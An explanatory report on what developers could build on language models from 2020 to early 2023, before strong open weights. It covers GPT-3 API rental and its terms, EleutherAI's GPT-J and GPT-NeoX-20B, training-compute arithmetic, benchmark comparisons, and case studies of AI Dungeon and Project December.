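# What Could Be Built on Language Models Before Strong Open Weights, 2020 to Early 2023

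## GPT-3, downloadable models and the question the period can answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. From mid-2020 to February 2023, the strongest models belonged to a handful of companies, which either kept them private or let customers use them over the internet for a fee. People also built on models that anyone could download, but most of these were much weaker. This changed after Meta, which owns Facebook, released a family of models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Copies soon spread well beyond the researchers Meta had meant them for, and within weeks hobbyists and university groups were making chatbots from them.

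### Base models, weights and access

Developers make a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers until it gets better at predicting the next token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The internal numbers are called weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run and retrain the model. Pre-training produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information about language and the world but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

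Later stages of training make a base model useful. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers, so that the model does what a user asks. Imitation is a shortcut in which a developer fine-tunes a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as needing a great deal of data and computing power, and the later stages as needing only a moderate amount of computing power but a lot of human labour. An organisation that could never pay for pre-training may therefore still afford the later stages, if it can get a base model. Such an organisation is a trailing actor, meaning that it cannot train a model near the frontier and depends on other people's models or on a weaker one of its own. Its downstream capability is what it can achieve with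 a system built on an existing model, after prompting, further training or added tools.

The owner of a model can share it in two main ways. With open weights, outsiders download the model's numerical parameters, under a licence that may still limit use. With access through an application programming interface (API), they send text to the owner's servers and get text back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes several differences between the two. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model by any method, compress it or remove parts of it, while an API customer can do only the retraining that the owner offers, at the owner's price. The holder can also run the model on local machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to another company. Holders can examine the network's activity as it processes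 a sentence, which much research on safety and interpretability requires. They can also keep using the model after the owner objects, because the owner cannot recall copied files.

Each of these freedoms has limits. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research needs more than the weights. Checking whether a model saw a test's questions during training, for example, requires the training data, which owners often withhold. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that the last freedom is more limited for large or heavily used models, because they tend to run in commercial data centres, where an owner's legal demands have more effect than on a private computer.

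Holding the weights also means doing work that an API provider would otherwise do. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, roughly estimates the difference. Producing 150 million English words through OpenAI's API would have cost about $4,000 and needed almost no expertise. Running a downloaded model of similar size for a day would have produced the same amount for about $240 of computing, but would also have needed about three months' work from a very able computer science graduate. The API was therefore the better choice for a small job, and a downloaded model would have been worth the effort only for steady, large-scale use.

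### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, introduced GPT-3, the model that shaped this period, on 28 May 2020 in *Language models are few-shot learners* (OpenAI, 2020) and a research paper of the same name (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens.

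On 11 June OpenAI opened an API to approved customers. In the launch announcement, the company gave three reasons for not releasing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). Sales would pay for research, the models were so large that few outsiders could run them, and the company could cut off harmful uses, which it could not do once the files were public.

Few-shot prompting made this arrangement useful to outsiders. Until then, adapting a language model to a task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. To get translations, a user would type several English sentences with their French versions and then one more English sentence. The weights do not change, so the method works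 as well through an API as on the user's own machine. A customer with no training data and no knowledge of machine learning could set up a new task in minutes.

GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several, a higher score than fine-tuned systems had reached. But on Natural Questions, which draws on finer details from Wikipedia, it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters.

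The same experiments show how much a prompting method can depend on the base model. In a test called LAMBADA, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues recast the test as fill-in-the-blank exercises with examples, which required no further training. The change raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model in the family by almost 20. LAMBADA is an extreme case, but Brown and colleagues found that the gap between results with and without examples widened with model size on many tasks.

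### Two formulas

Two short calculations explain who could make such models and who could run them. The first gives training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For every token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much, or four more. For GPT-3:

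6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 operations because they use the unrounded parameter count. The formula leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with each other, which they put at under 10% of the total for models like these. A machine performing 10^15 operations a second would need about ten years to complete the training. Rethink Priorities estimates the computing cost of the final training run at $12 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $33 million.

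Models trained with equal compute can differ in quality. The same organisation estimates that a better balance between parameters and training tokens, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, would have produced a model as good as GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. Knowledge of this kind later helped make small models strong.

The second formula gives the memory needed to hold a model:

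memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

At the usual two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB. The best data-centre graphics processors of 2022 had 80 GB of memory, so a user would have needed at least five just to load the model. A model with 6 billion parameters takes 12 GB and fits on a good gaming card. If each parameter is stored less precisely, at half a byte, a model of GPT-3's size would take 87.5 GB. Ordinary fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as the two-byte figure, because the software must keep extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts.

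### MMLU and HumanEval

Comparing what people built requires a common measure, and two tests recur throughout the period. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and experts would score an estimated 89.8% or so, a figure based partly on guesswork. The tester shows the model up to five solved questions and then a new one, and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability.

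The first MMLU results are mixed. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, so on this test a weaker base model gave users almost nothing to work with. But UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9%. It was made by fine-tuning T5, whose weights Google had released, on older question-answering datasets. A small open model, improved cheaply, had beaten the large rented one. However, UnifiedQA's extra training consisted of answering questions, as MMLU does, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

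HumanEval covers programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 short problems by hand, because solutions to existing exercises were all over the code that models train on. Each problem describes a function in the language Python. The tester runs the model's code against a set of checks, 7.7 per problem on average, and counts it as correct if it passes all of them. Scores come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

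pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k attempts fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, and the test score is the average over all problems.

MMLU and HumanEval leave out most of what a customer would pay for. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free writing is hard to grade, so MMLU does not measure whether a model can write a usable letter or hold a conversation. HumanEval tests whether a model can write self-contained functions, not whether it can maintain a large program. Neither test measures how well a system follows instructions over a long exchange, how often it invents facts in ordinary use, or what it costs to run.

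These benchmarks also have faults as tests of what they are meant to measure. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked a subset of questions by hand and found errors in a non-negligible share of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more checks to HumanEval and caught a significant amount of wrong code that the original checks had missed.

A different worry is contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) matched 27.7% of MMLU's entries to text in one large training collection. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found a rate of 13.8% in a sample of 513 questions and estimated that contamination raised models' scores by three to five percentage points, depending on the subject area. If it helped the models of 2020–2023 by a similar amount, it could explain a lead of two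 or three points on MMLU, but probably not a lead of twenty.

### Ten models and their terms of access

This report is mostly about ten models. OpenAI made GPT-3 and ChatGPT. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, made GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta made OPT-175B and LLaMA, and Google made Flan-T5. BigScience, an international research collaboration, made BLOOM, and Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI made GLM-130B.

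| Model | Parameters | Date | Access at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 28 May 2020 (API: 11 June 2020) | API only, for approved customers |
| GPT-Neo | up to 2.7 billion | March 2021 | Free download |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | Free download |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 | Free download |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | May 2022 | Weights on request, for non-commercial research |
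| BLOOM | 176 billion | July 2022 | Free download; licence forbids certain uses |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | August 2022 | Weights on application, for non-commercial research |
| Flan-T5 | up to 11 billion | October 2022 | Free download |
| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI's website only; API from March 2023 |
| LLaMA | 7 to 65 billion | 24 February 2023 | Weights on request, for non-commercial research; unauthorised copies public from early March |

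Open weights were available for almost all of the period "before strong open weights", and by the summer of 2022 some downloadable models were as large as GPT-3. Rethink Priorities counts 23 months from GPT-3's publication to OPT-175B, the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could obtain. Even so, as of 15 November 2022 its researcher was 90% confident that no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and immediately downloadable by anyone. GLM-130B came closest. The case studies are inconsistent about whether downloading it required approval, and the table follows the stricter account. Size also limited access. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes 352 GB, so most people who were free to download it could not run it. By comparison, the smallest LLaMA takes 14 GB.

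### The question

If trailing actors lack competitive open weights, how much can they still build by renting, by improving weaker models, or by training their own?

Renting gives developers access to the strongest model on sale, but the owner can change the terms. Improving a weaker model gives them full control, but its value depends on whether tuning, prompting and tools can make up for a poor base. LAMBADA and UnifiedQA suggest opposite answers. Training a new model avoids both problems, but few could afford it. Rethink Priorities' researcher was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its class came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with one. Lack of computing power was the main obstacle, ahead of lack of expertise.

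The question is relevant today because developers could stop releasing weights. Downloadable models now tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If releases stopped, the existing files would remain in use, but the gap would grow as closed models improved, and trailing actors would move back towards their 2021 position.

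The years before LLaMA come close to a natural experiment on that position, because many people wanted to build on language models but couldn't get the best weights, and then fairly strong weights appeared almost overnight. But ChatGPT, released only twelve weeks before LLaMA, complicates the comparison. It showed a huge public what an instruction-tuned model could do, and it gave anyone who wanted to imitate it a supply of good answers to copy. The burst of building in the spring of 2023 therefore has at least two possible causes. Separating them requires both the record of what people managed with weaker models and experiments in which only the base model changes.

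## Products built by renting GPT-3

From June 2020, developers who wanted to build on GPT-3, the strongest language model on sale, had to rent it through OpenAI's API. OpenAI decided who could use it, for what purposes and at what price, and changed these terms several times before LLaMA appeared.

### Terms and prices

For the first 17 months, developers had to join a waiting list. API access let them experiment, but they needed a second approval, called production review, to launch a product. OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. The application's open-endedness was a key factor. OpenAI considered tools especially easy to misuse if they let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it preferred products that kept a person in the loop, capped the length of inputs and outputs, or stuck to one topic. It could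 end access over harassment, spam, deception or weak safeguards, so a developer could lose the service because of what its users typed.

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, a major investor, for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). No other company could then expect to get the model itself. The API had already attracted tens of thousands of applications, and OpenAI assured its customers that the deal would not affect them.

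OpenAI began charging for GPT-3 on 1 October 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* lists a free trial of 100,000 tokens, a $100 monthly plan for 2 million tokens (5 cents per 1,000) and a $400 monthly plan for 10 million (4 cents per 1,000). OpenAI later charged a flat 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, and much less for smaller versions. Curie, the second largest, cost a tenth as much as Davinci.

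In March 2021, OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* that GPT-3 had more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers, many of them without a background in AI or software engineering. GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, an average of about 15 million per application, though a few large customers may well have accounted for most of the words. The figures do not show how many of the 300 applications had paying users.

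On 18 November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list in the countries it served (OpenAI, 2021). It still reviewed products before launch, and it published a list of forbidden content, which included hate, harassment, political campaigning and anything meant to arouse sexual excitement. OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful from acceptable material.

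On 1 September 2022, OpenAI cut Davinci's price to 2 cents per 1,000 tokens (OpenAI, 2022). Rethink Priorities' estimate of $4,000 for 150 million words fits this price. A year earlier, the same text would have cost about $12,000. In March 2023, the API version of ChatGPT went on sale at a tenth of the price of the previous best GPT-3 model, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI*.

### Prompts, retrieval and fine-tuning

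API customers had no direct access to GPT-3's weights, but they had three ways to get better results from it. The cheapest was to write better prompts, and copywriting companies built businesses largely on this. Sacra's *OpenAI API Enabled Rapid AI Apps* describes how Jasper, one of these companies, paid OpenAI for each piece of text and put its own effort into prompts, templates, editing tools and distribution. With a template, the user enters a product's name and selling points, the software inserts them into instructions the company has already tested, and the model writes a draft for the user to edit.

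Products like this suited OpenAI's review because the texts were short, the purpose was narrow and a person normally read the draft before publishing it. Sacra, an investment-research firm, reports that these writing tools earned real revenue almost immediately. Jasper's chief executive, Dave Rogenmoser, credited OpenAI's choice of an API with letting many more people use the technology. The API also let competitors such as Copy.ai rent the same model, so Jasper had to compete on what it built around GPT-3.

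A second method, retrieval, gave the model information that was missing from its training data. A developer uploaded a company's documents, and when a user asked a question, OpenAI's software searched them for relevant passages and added these to the prompt before GPT-3 answered. A related service searched labelled examples and added those most similar to the new case. Algolia, which sells search software, tested GPT-3 on 2.1 million news articles. According to OpenAI, Algolia measured a precision of at least 91% and answered complex questions four times as often as with BERT, a much smaller model that Google had released openly in 2018. Both companies had a product to sell, but the comparison suggests that even a good search system gained a lot from a stronger model.

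Fine-tuning was the third method. OpenAI tested a public service in mid-2021 and opened it generally on 14 December. The customer supplied a file of examples and ran one command. OpenAI then trained a custom version on its own servers and rented it to the customer, who never received the weights. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reports that one customer raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%, cutting errors by about 70%. Another customer halved its error rate by adding new data every week. These are presumably among OpenAI's best examples. Rachel Lim, an engineer on the project, told EnterpriseAI (2021) that fine-tuning made the difference between "a cool demo that you can show on Twitter" and a product good enough for paying users.

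Customers also benefited from OpenAI's improvements to GPT-3. During 2021 OpenAI added versions that followed instructions better, and anyone could switch to them by changing a line of code. But its 2022 price cut did not apply to fine-tuned models, so the customers who had done the most to adapt GPT-3 gained nothing from it.

### AI Dungeon

The text game AI Dungeon ran on three successive OpenAI models between 2019 and 2020, so it gives some idea of how much a stronger base model added to a single product. It later became the best-known example of a conflict between a customer and the model's owner.

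Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. He wanted software that could act as the game master in Dungeons & Dragons, who describes the world and decides what happens when players do something unexpected. According to *2019*, part of the history series 50 Years of Text Games, he used a small version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with 117 million parameters. OpenAI had released that version's weights. The model offered players a menu of actions, many of them nonsensical, and the stories soon stopped making sense.

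In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton fine-tuned it on stories from an interactive fiction website and replaced the menu with a box where players could type anything. The new version drew 100,000 players in a week and passed a million by February 2020. Having the weights also meant paying to distribute them. Every new session copied five gigabytes between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents, and the bill reached $50,000 in three days. The university laboratory that had been paying was about to stop. Walton took the game offline, moved the files to a peer-to-peer network and founded a company, Latitude, with his brother.

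OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Latitude's *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade* describes several weeks of joint work, including fine-tuning on data from the game and trials comparing the models on live players. Subscribers got the resulting model, Dragon, while free players stayed on GPT-2. Walton reported a story that stayed coherent for hundreds of actions. The writer Janelle Shane, in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), also noticed more coherence and a longer memory, but thought the best uses would still need a human editor. Both accounts are impressions, and Latitude was changing the game's interface at the same time. But Latitude had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on adventure stories, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

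Latitude could adjust much of the software around the model. Walton (2020) explained on Twitter that the game trimmed unfinished sentences, blocked certain tokens and sent only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story with each request. Players could pin facts to be included every time, and a separate model checked for sentences showing that a player had completed a quest. None of this gave the game a dependable map or inventory, because GPT-3 only continued text and kept no record of the world it described. When a player wrote a custom opening, GPT-2 produced the first continuation, so that people could not use a game subscription to get GPT-3 without paying OpenAI for the API.

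AI Dungeon was the kind of open-ended product that OpenAI's rules discouraged, but OpenAI had exempted Latitude from the content filters it required of most customers, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). In April 2021, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system had found players generating sexual stories about children, and it demanded immediate action. Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says instead that Latitude learned of such stories early that year and approached OpenAI itself. Latitude agreed with the ban on this material, but had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex in general and ordinary fantasy violence. It built its own because it believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

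Latitude turned on the filter on 26 April without telling its players. The filter was crude enough to flag a mention of an "8-year-old laptop", and players soon learned that staff would read flagged stories even if they were private. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* records a fall in the game's Google Play rating from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Some players left for NovelAI, a new competitor that used open weights. Latitude's difficulty went beyond a bad filter, because the company wanted to keep allowing sexual content that involved only adults. One player, who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories, analysed 188,000 of them and found words suggesting sexual content in 31%. Much of this presumably involved only adults.

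The dispute also showed that a company renting a model could not fix problems in the base model, even with better filters. Players discovered unsafe material in the stories that Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude deleted it and trained a new version, but then found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe material, which Latitude could not remove. The game kept producing forbidden scenes unprompted, and Latitude banned some players for text that the model had written.

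Latitude also could not control where its players' writing went. In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from their stories appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who labeled sexual content involving children for one of OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge. Latitude says it was slow to inform players partly because OpenAI had to approve its public statements. Latitude wrote both of its accounts after changing suppliers, and they may be more favorable to it than OpenAI's version would be, but in them Latitude also admits serious mistakes.

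The two companies reached a compromise in August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes Latitude's announcement that requests which triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked. Players would have to accept slower responses. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month.

The game survived, and Latitude gradually reduced its dependence on OpenAI. It rebuilt Griffin, one of its models, as a fine-tuned GPT-J, according to a Latitude roadmap. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* says the company replaced Dragon's model with Jurassic-2 Mid, a 17-billion-parameter model rented from the Israeli company AI21. By early 2024, Latitude's *AI Models and Change Log* listed the downloadable Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reports that Latitude's newest platform, Voyage, uses Google's Gemini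 models.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, a game designer who had made 19 games mostly by himself, opened Project December in 2020, using a login borrowed from a beta tester. Users could talk to existing artificial personalities or create their own from a short description and one sample line of speech. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that GPT-3 needed a fair amount of steering to hold a conversation. When continuing a dialogue, it would write the user's next line as well as its own, so his software had to filter out the user's line. The software also rejected any reply that exactly repeated the previous one, since repetition in the prompt tends to lead to more repetition.

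Conversation was an expensive use of the API. The model remembered nothing between requests, so the program had to send the earlier dialogue again with every message, and OpenAI charged for text sent as well as text returned. Suppose each exchange adds 60 tokens. The first request then uses 60 tokens, the second 120, and so on, so a conversation of n exchanges uses

60 × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens

Sixteen exchanges use 8,160 tokens in total, which cost 49 cents at 6 cents per 1,000, although the finished conversation is only 960 tokens long. Rohrer charged about the same. Fifty cents' worth of credits bought a user about 16 replies from a GPT-3 personality, which then "died", or about 100 replies from GPT-2.

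One user, Joshua, simulated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and the San Francisco Chronicle told his story in 2021. OpenAI then warned Rohrer that he had to record and monitor conversations or stop using GPT-3. Rohrer said OpenAI feared that a depressed user might ask the program whether to commit suicide and be told yes, or that someone might take the program's advice on how to vote. He considered the monitoring a gross violation of privacy and refused. NDTV reported in September that OpenAI had ended his access.

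The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI's decision and called the project snake oil. The suicide example is serious, and a service without monitoring could not have caught it. But Rohrer could not keep using GPT-3 except on OpenAI's terms. Project December lost its strongest model but did not have to close, because he had already connected it to GPT-2 and GPT-J.

### Renting as a substitute for weights

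For many businesses, the API made open weights nearly unnecessary. A copywriting company needed a capable model quickly and had no reason to inspect its internals. To hold the weights itself in 2021, it would have had to hire specialists to run a weaker model. Distributing the model files could also be expensive for a developer whose product suddenly became popular, as AI Dungeon's hosting bill shows. The two disputes are not representative of OpenAI's customers, because the press had little reason to cover the hundreds of applications that passed review and ran without trouble.

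Rethink Priorities observes that people could use and fine-tune GPT-3 through the API but still wanted direct access to weights, and that several organisations later built similar models and shared them. This is only weak evidence that renting was a poor basis for products, because much of the demand came from researchers, who wanted to study the models.

AI Dungeon and Project December are better evidence, because both had users and had made GPT-3 work. Their trouble came from OpenAI's rules, which prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning could not have solved. But AI Dungeon's developer, Latitude, later replaced OpenAI partly with another rented model. This is evidence that it did not need weights for everything, and that some of its trouble came from having a single supplier. Competition among API owners could reduce that problem, but it would not have helped much with uses that every large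 supplier was likely to forbid, or with customers who could not let private text leave their own machines.

Open weights may also have made GPT-3 cheaper to rent. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* points out that Eteria was offering BLOOM, a downloadable model of GPT-3's size, at 4 cents per 1,000 tokens when OpenAI charged 6 cents. OpenAI then cut its price to 2 cents. The timing is weak evidence that competition caused the cut, since Eteria still had a waiting list and OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run its models.

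Downloadable models served developers like Walton and Rohrer mainly as a fallback, and in 2021 falling back meant accepting worse text. The Verge's *AI Dungeon's creator Latitude launches new Voyage game platform* (2021) noted that open-source projects had struggled to compete with OpenAI but were improving. Walton, who expected to host most of Latitude's models himself eventually, told the site that December, "I don't think that gap will be around that long."

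## GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and what was built on them

GPT-J, the model that both Latitude and Jason Rohrer fell back on, came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers. The group formed in July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 appeared, to make a similar model that anyone could download. CoreWeave, a cloud company that later gave it computing power, names Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as the founders. Few early members did machine learning for a living, and most were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. EleutherAI later described the effort as a hobby project that got out of hand.

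Between the end of 2020 and February 2022, the volunteers released a large training dataset and several models. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Anyone could run these models, retrain them and sell products based on them, so the work built on them shows what outsiders could do with full control of a weaker model.

### The Pile, GPT-Neo and GPT-J

OpenAI's paper described GPT-3 in enough detail for others to imitate it, but OpenAI did not release the training text, software or weights. Volunteers could collect their own text and write their own software, but they needed a donor to provide the computing power.

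EleutherAI first assembled the training text, an 825 GiB collection from 22 sources called the Pile. This took a lot of work but no outside funding. According to CoreWeave, no public dataset of that size and quality existed at the time. GPT-3 had been trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia. The Pile added large amounts of technical writing, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, program code and machine-generated mathematics exercises. Some of its books came from Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated copies.

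Much better-funded developers used the Pile too. AI21, which later rented a model to Latitude, confirmed privately to EleutherAI that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the dataset. Meta used the Pile's pirated book collection to train LLaMA, as *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges.

EleutherAI's first models were small. It released GPT-Neo in March 2021, in versions with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June. Ben Wang wrote GPT-J's training software in JAX, the Google programming library that gave the model its "J", and Aran Komatsuzaki helped to design the experiments. InfoQ (2021) reports that training took about five weeks on a v3-256, a block of Google's specialised AI chips. According to the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, GPT-J would have been impossible without the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends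 such chips to researchers. Google had not released a comparable model when Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, wondered who at the company was providing the computing power and what they thought of the result.

GPT-J read about 400 billion tokens, so its training took

6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 operations

or about 5% of GPT-3's total. The Decoder describes it as a match for Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, which EleutherAI estimated to be of similar size. EleutherAI was therefore giving away roughly what OpenAI sold as its mid-range product.

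GPT-J could be downloaded as a 9 GB file, which was enough to run the model, or as a 61 GB file that also held the extra numbers needed for further training. Many hobbyists could use the smaller file on a home computer. Ordinary fine-tuning needed rented or borrowed hardware, but only for hours or days.

### The GPT-NeoX-20B training run

GPT-NeoX-20B took more than a year. Work on its software began in December 2020, and most of the people doing it had other jobs. EleutherAI (2022) describes months of shipping delays during the global chip shortage, followed by a great deal of debugging. CoreWeave donated the computing, providing 96 Nvidia A100 processors in 12 servers.

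*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 44-layer network that largely follows GPT-3, with a few changes borrowed from GPT-J. One changes how the network tracks word order. GPT-3 learned a separate marker for each position in the text. GPT-NeoX-20B instead rotates part of the list of numbers that represents each token, by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the network compares two tokens, the rotation's effect depends only on the difference between their angles, and so on how far apart they are. Each layer also has one part that moves information between tokens and another that processes each token separately. GPT-NeoX-20B runs these two parts side by side instead of in sequence, a change that had made training 15% faster in GPT-J's software.

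EleutherAI could not afford to test many settings before training GPT-NeoX-20B, as a large company normally would, so it took most of them from GPT-3's paper. It chose a learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, between those OpenAI had listed for models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. It copied the amount of text per step from the largest GPT-3. Black and colleagues concede that these settings were almost certainly not the best for a network with different data and a different design. They also found a programming mistake in the layers too late to restart, though small-scale tests suggested that it did no harm.

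No single processor could hold the model and its training data structures, so the software split each copy across eight of them. Twelve copies worked on different text at once and pooled their corrections. The run lasted 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens:

150,000 × 3.15 million ≈ 472 billion tokens

6 × 20 billion × 472 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 operations

That is 18% of GPT-3's training compute. The hardware figures allow a rough check. Each processor averaged 117 trillion operations a second, and the run took 1,830 hours:

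96 × 117 trillion × 1,830 × 3,600 ≈ 7.4 × 10^22 operations

The second figure is about a third higher, as expected, because the software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This raises the factor of 6 in the formula to roughly 8.

EleutherAI trained the model on the Pile for more than one pass, although common practice was to use each text only once. It recalls letting the run continue because the results kept improving, and it puts the total at 400 billion tokens, somewhat less than the step count implies. By either count, the model was trained on at least 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. A few months later, DeepMind's researchers recommended a ratio of about 20, which EleutherAI had reached by accident.

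### How GPT-NeoX-20B compared with GPT-3

EleutherAI's own tests put the new model between Curie and Davinci, the full GPT-3. The scores below are percentages, without examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J | Curie | GPT-NeoX-20B | Davinci |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
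| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 8.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 34.2 |
| MMLU | 27.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.4 |

GPT-NeoX-20B was three points behind Davinci at finishing a passage but 15 points behind on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. OpenAI had reported a much higher TriviaQA score for GPT-3 using a different procedure, so only scores within the table can be compared. Users would have noticed a much larger difference between the models when asking for facts than when judging how natural their sentences sounded.

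Black and colleagues write that their models consistently beat GPT-3 at arithmetic. Their results support this for the smaller versions of GPT-3, but Davinci, the largest, was ahead on eight of ten arithmetic tasks, level on one and behind only on two-digit subtraction. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-NeoX-20B added two-digit numbers correctly 99.2% of the time, compared with 5.1% for FairSeq-13B, a downloadable model from Meta's researchers. The difference in size is far too small to explain that gap, so the cause is probably the training text.

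GPT-NeoX-20B probably had not learned to add. Given five examples, its accuracy fell from 99.2% on two-digit sums to 59.9% on three digits, 15.2% on four and 3.3% on five, whereas a person who knows how to carry a digit can use the same method on longer numbers. Black and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence of general skill, and cite evidence that GPT-J did better on calculations that appeared more often in the Pile. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-NeoX-20B did not exceed 6.5% in any category, even with examples.

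On HellaSwag, however, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, GPT-NeoX-20B scored four standard deviations below the smaller FairSeq-13B. Black and colleagues first suspected that the Pile contained too little ordinary prose, but their model beat FairSeq-13B on LAMBADA, which also uses ordinary prose. They could not explain the HellaSwag result.

The training data also seems to have affected how much a model gained from examples in its prompt. Five examples raised the average score of GPT-NeoX-20B by 6.0 points and GPT-J by 5.3, but FairSeq-13B by only 1.8. Black and colleagues suggest that their two models benefited more because both were trained on the Pile. If so, the value of few-shot prompting depends on a base model's training data as well as its size.

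### The disputed MMLU score

The published MMLU results seem to contradict each other. Black and colleagues call GPT-NeoX-20B's performance with five examples "dominant" compared with GPT-3's, but Touvron and colleagues list 33.6% for GPT-NeoX-20B and 43.9% for GPT-3.

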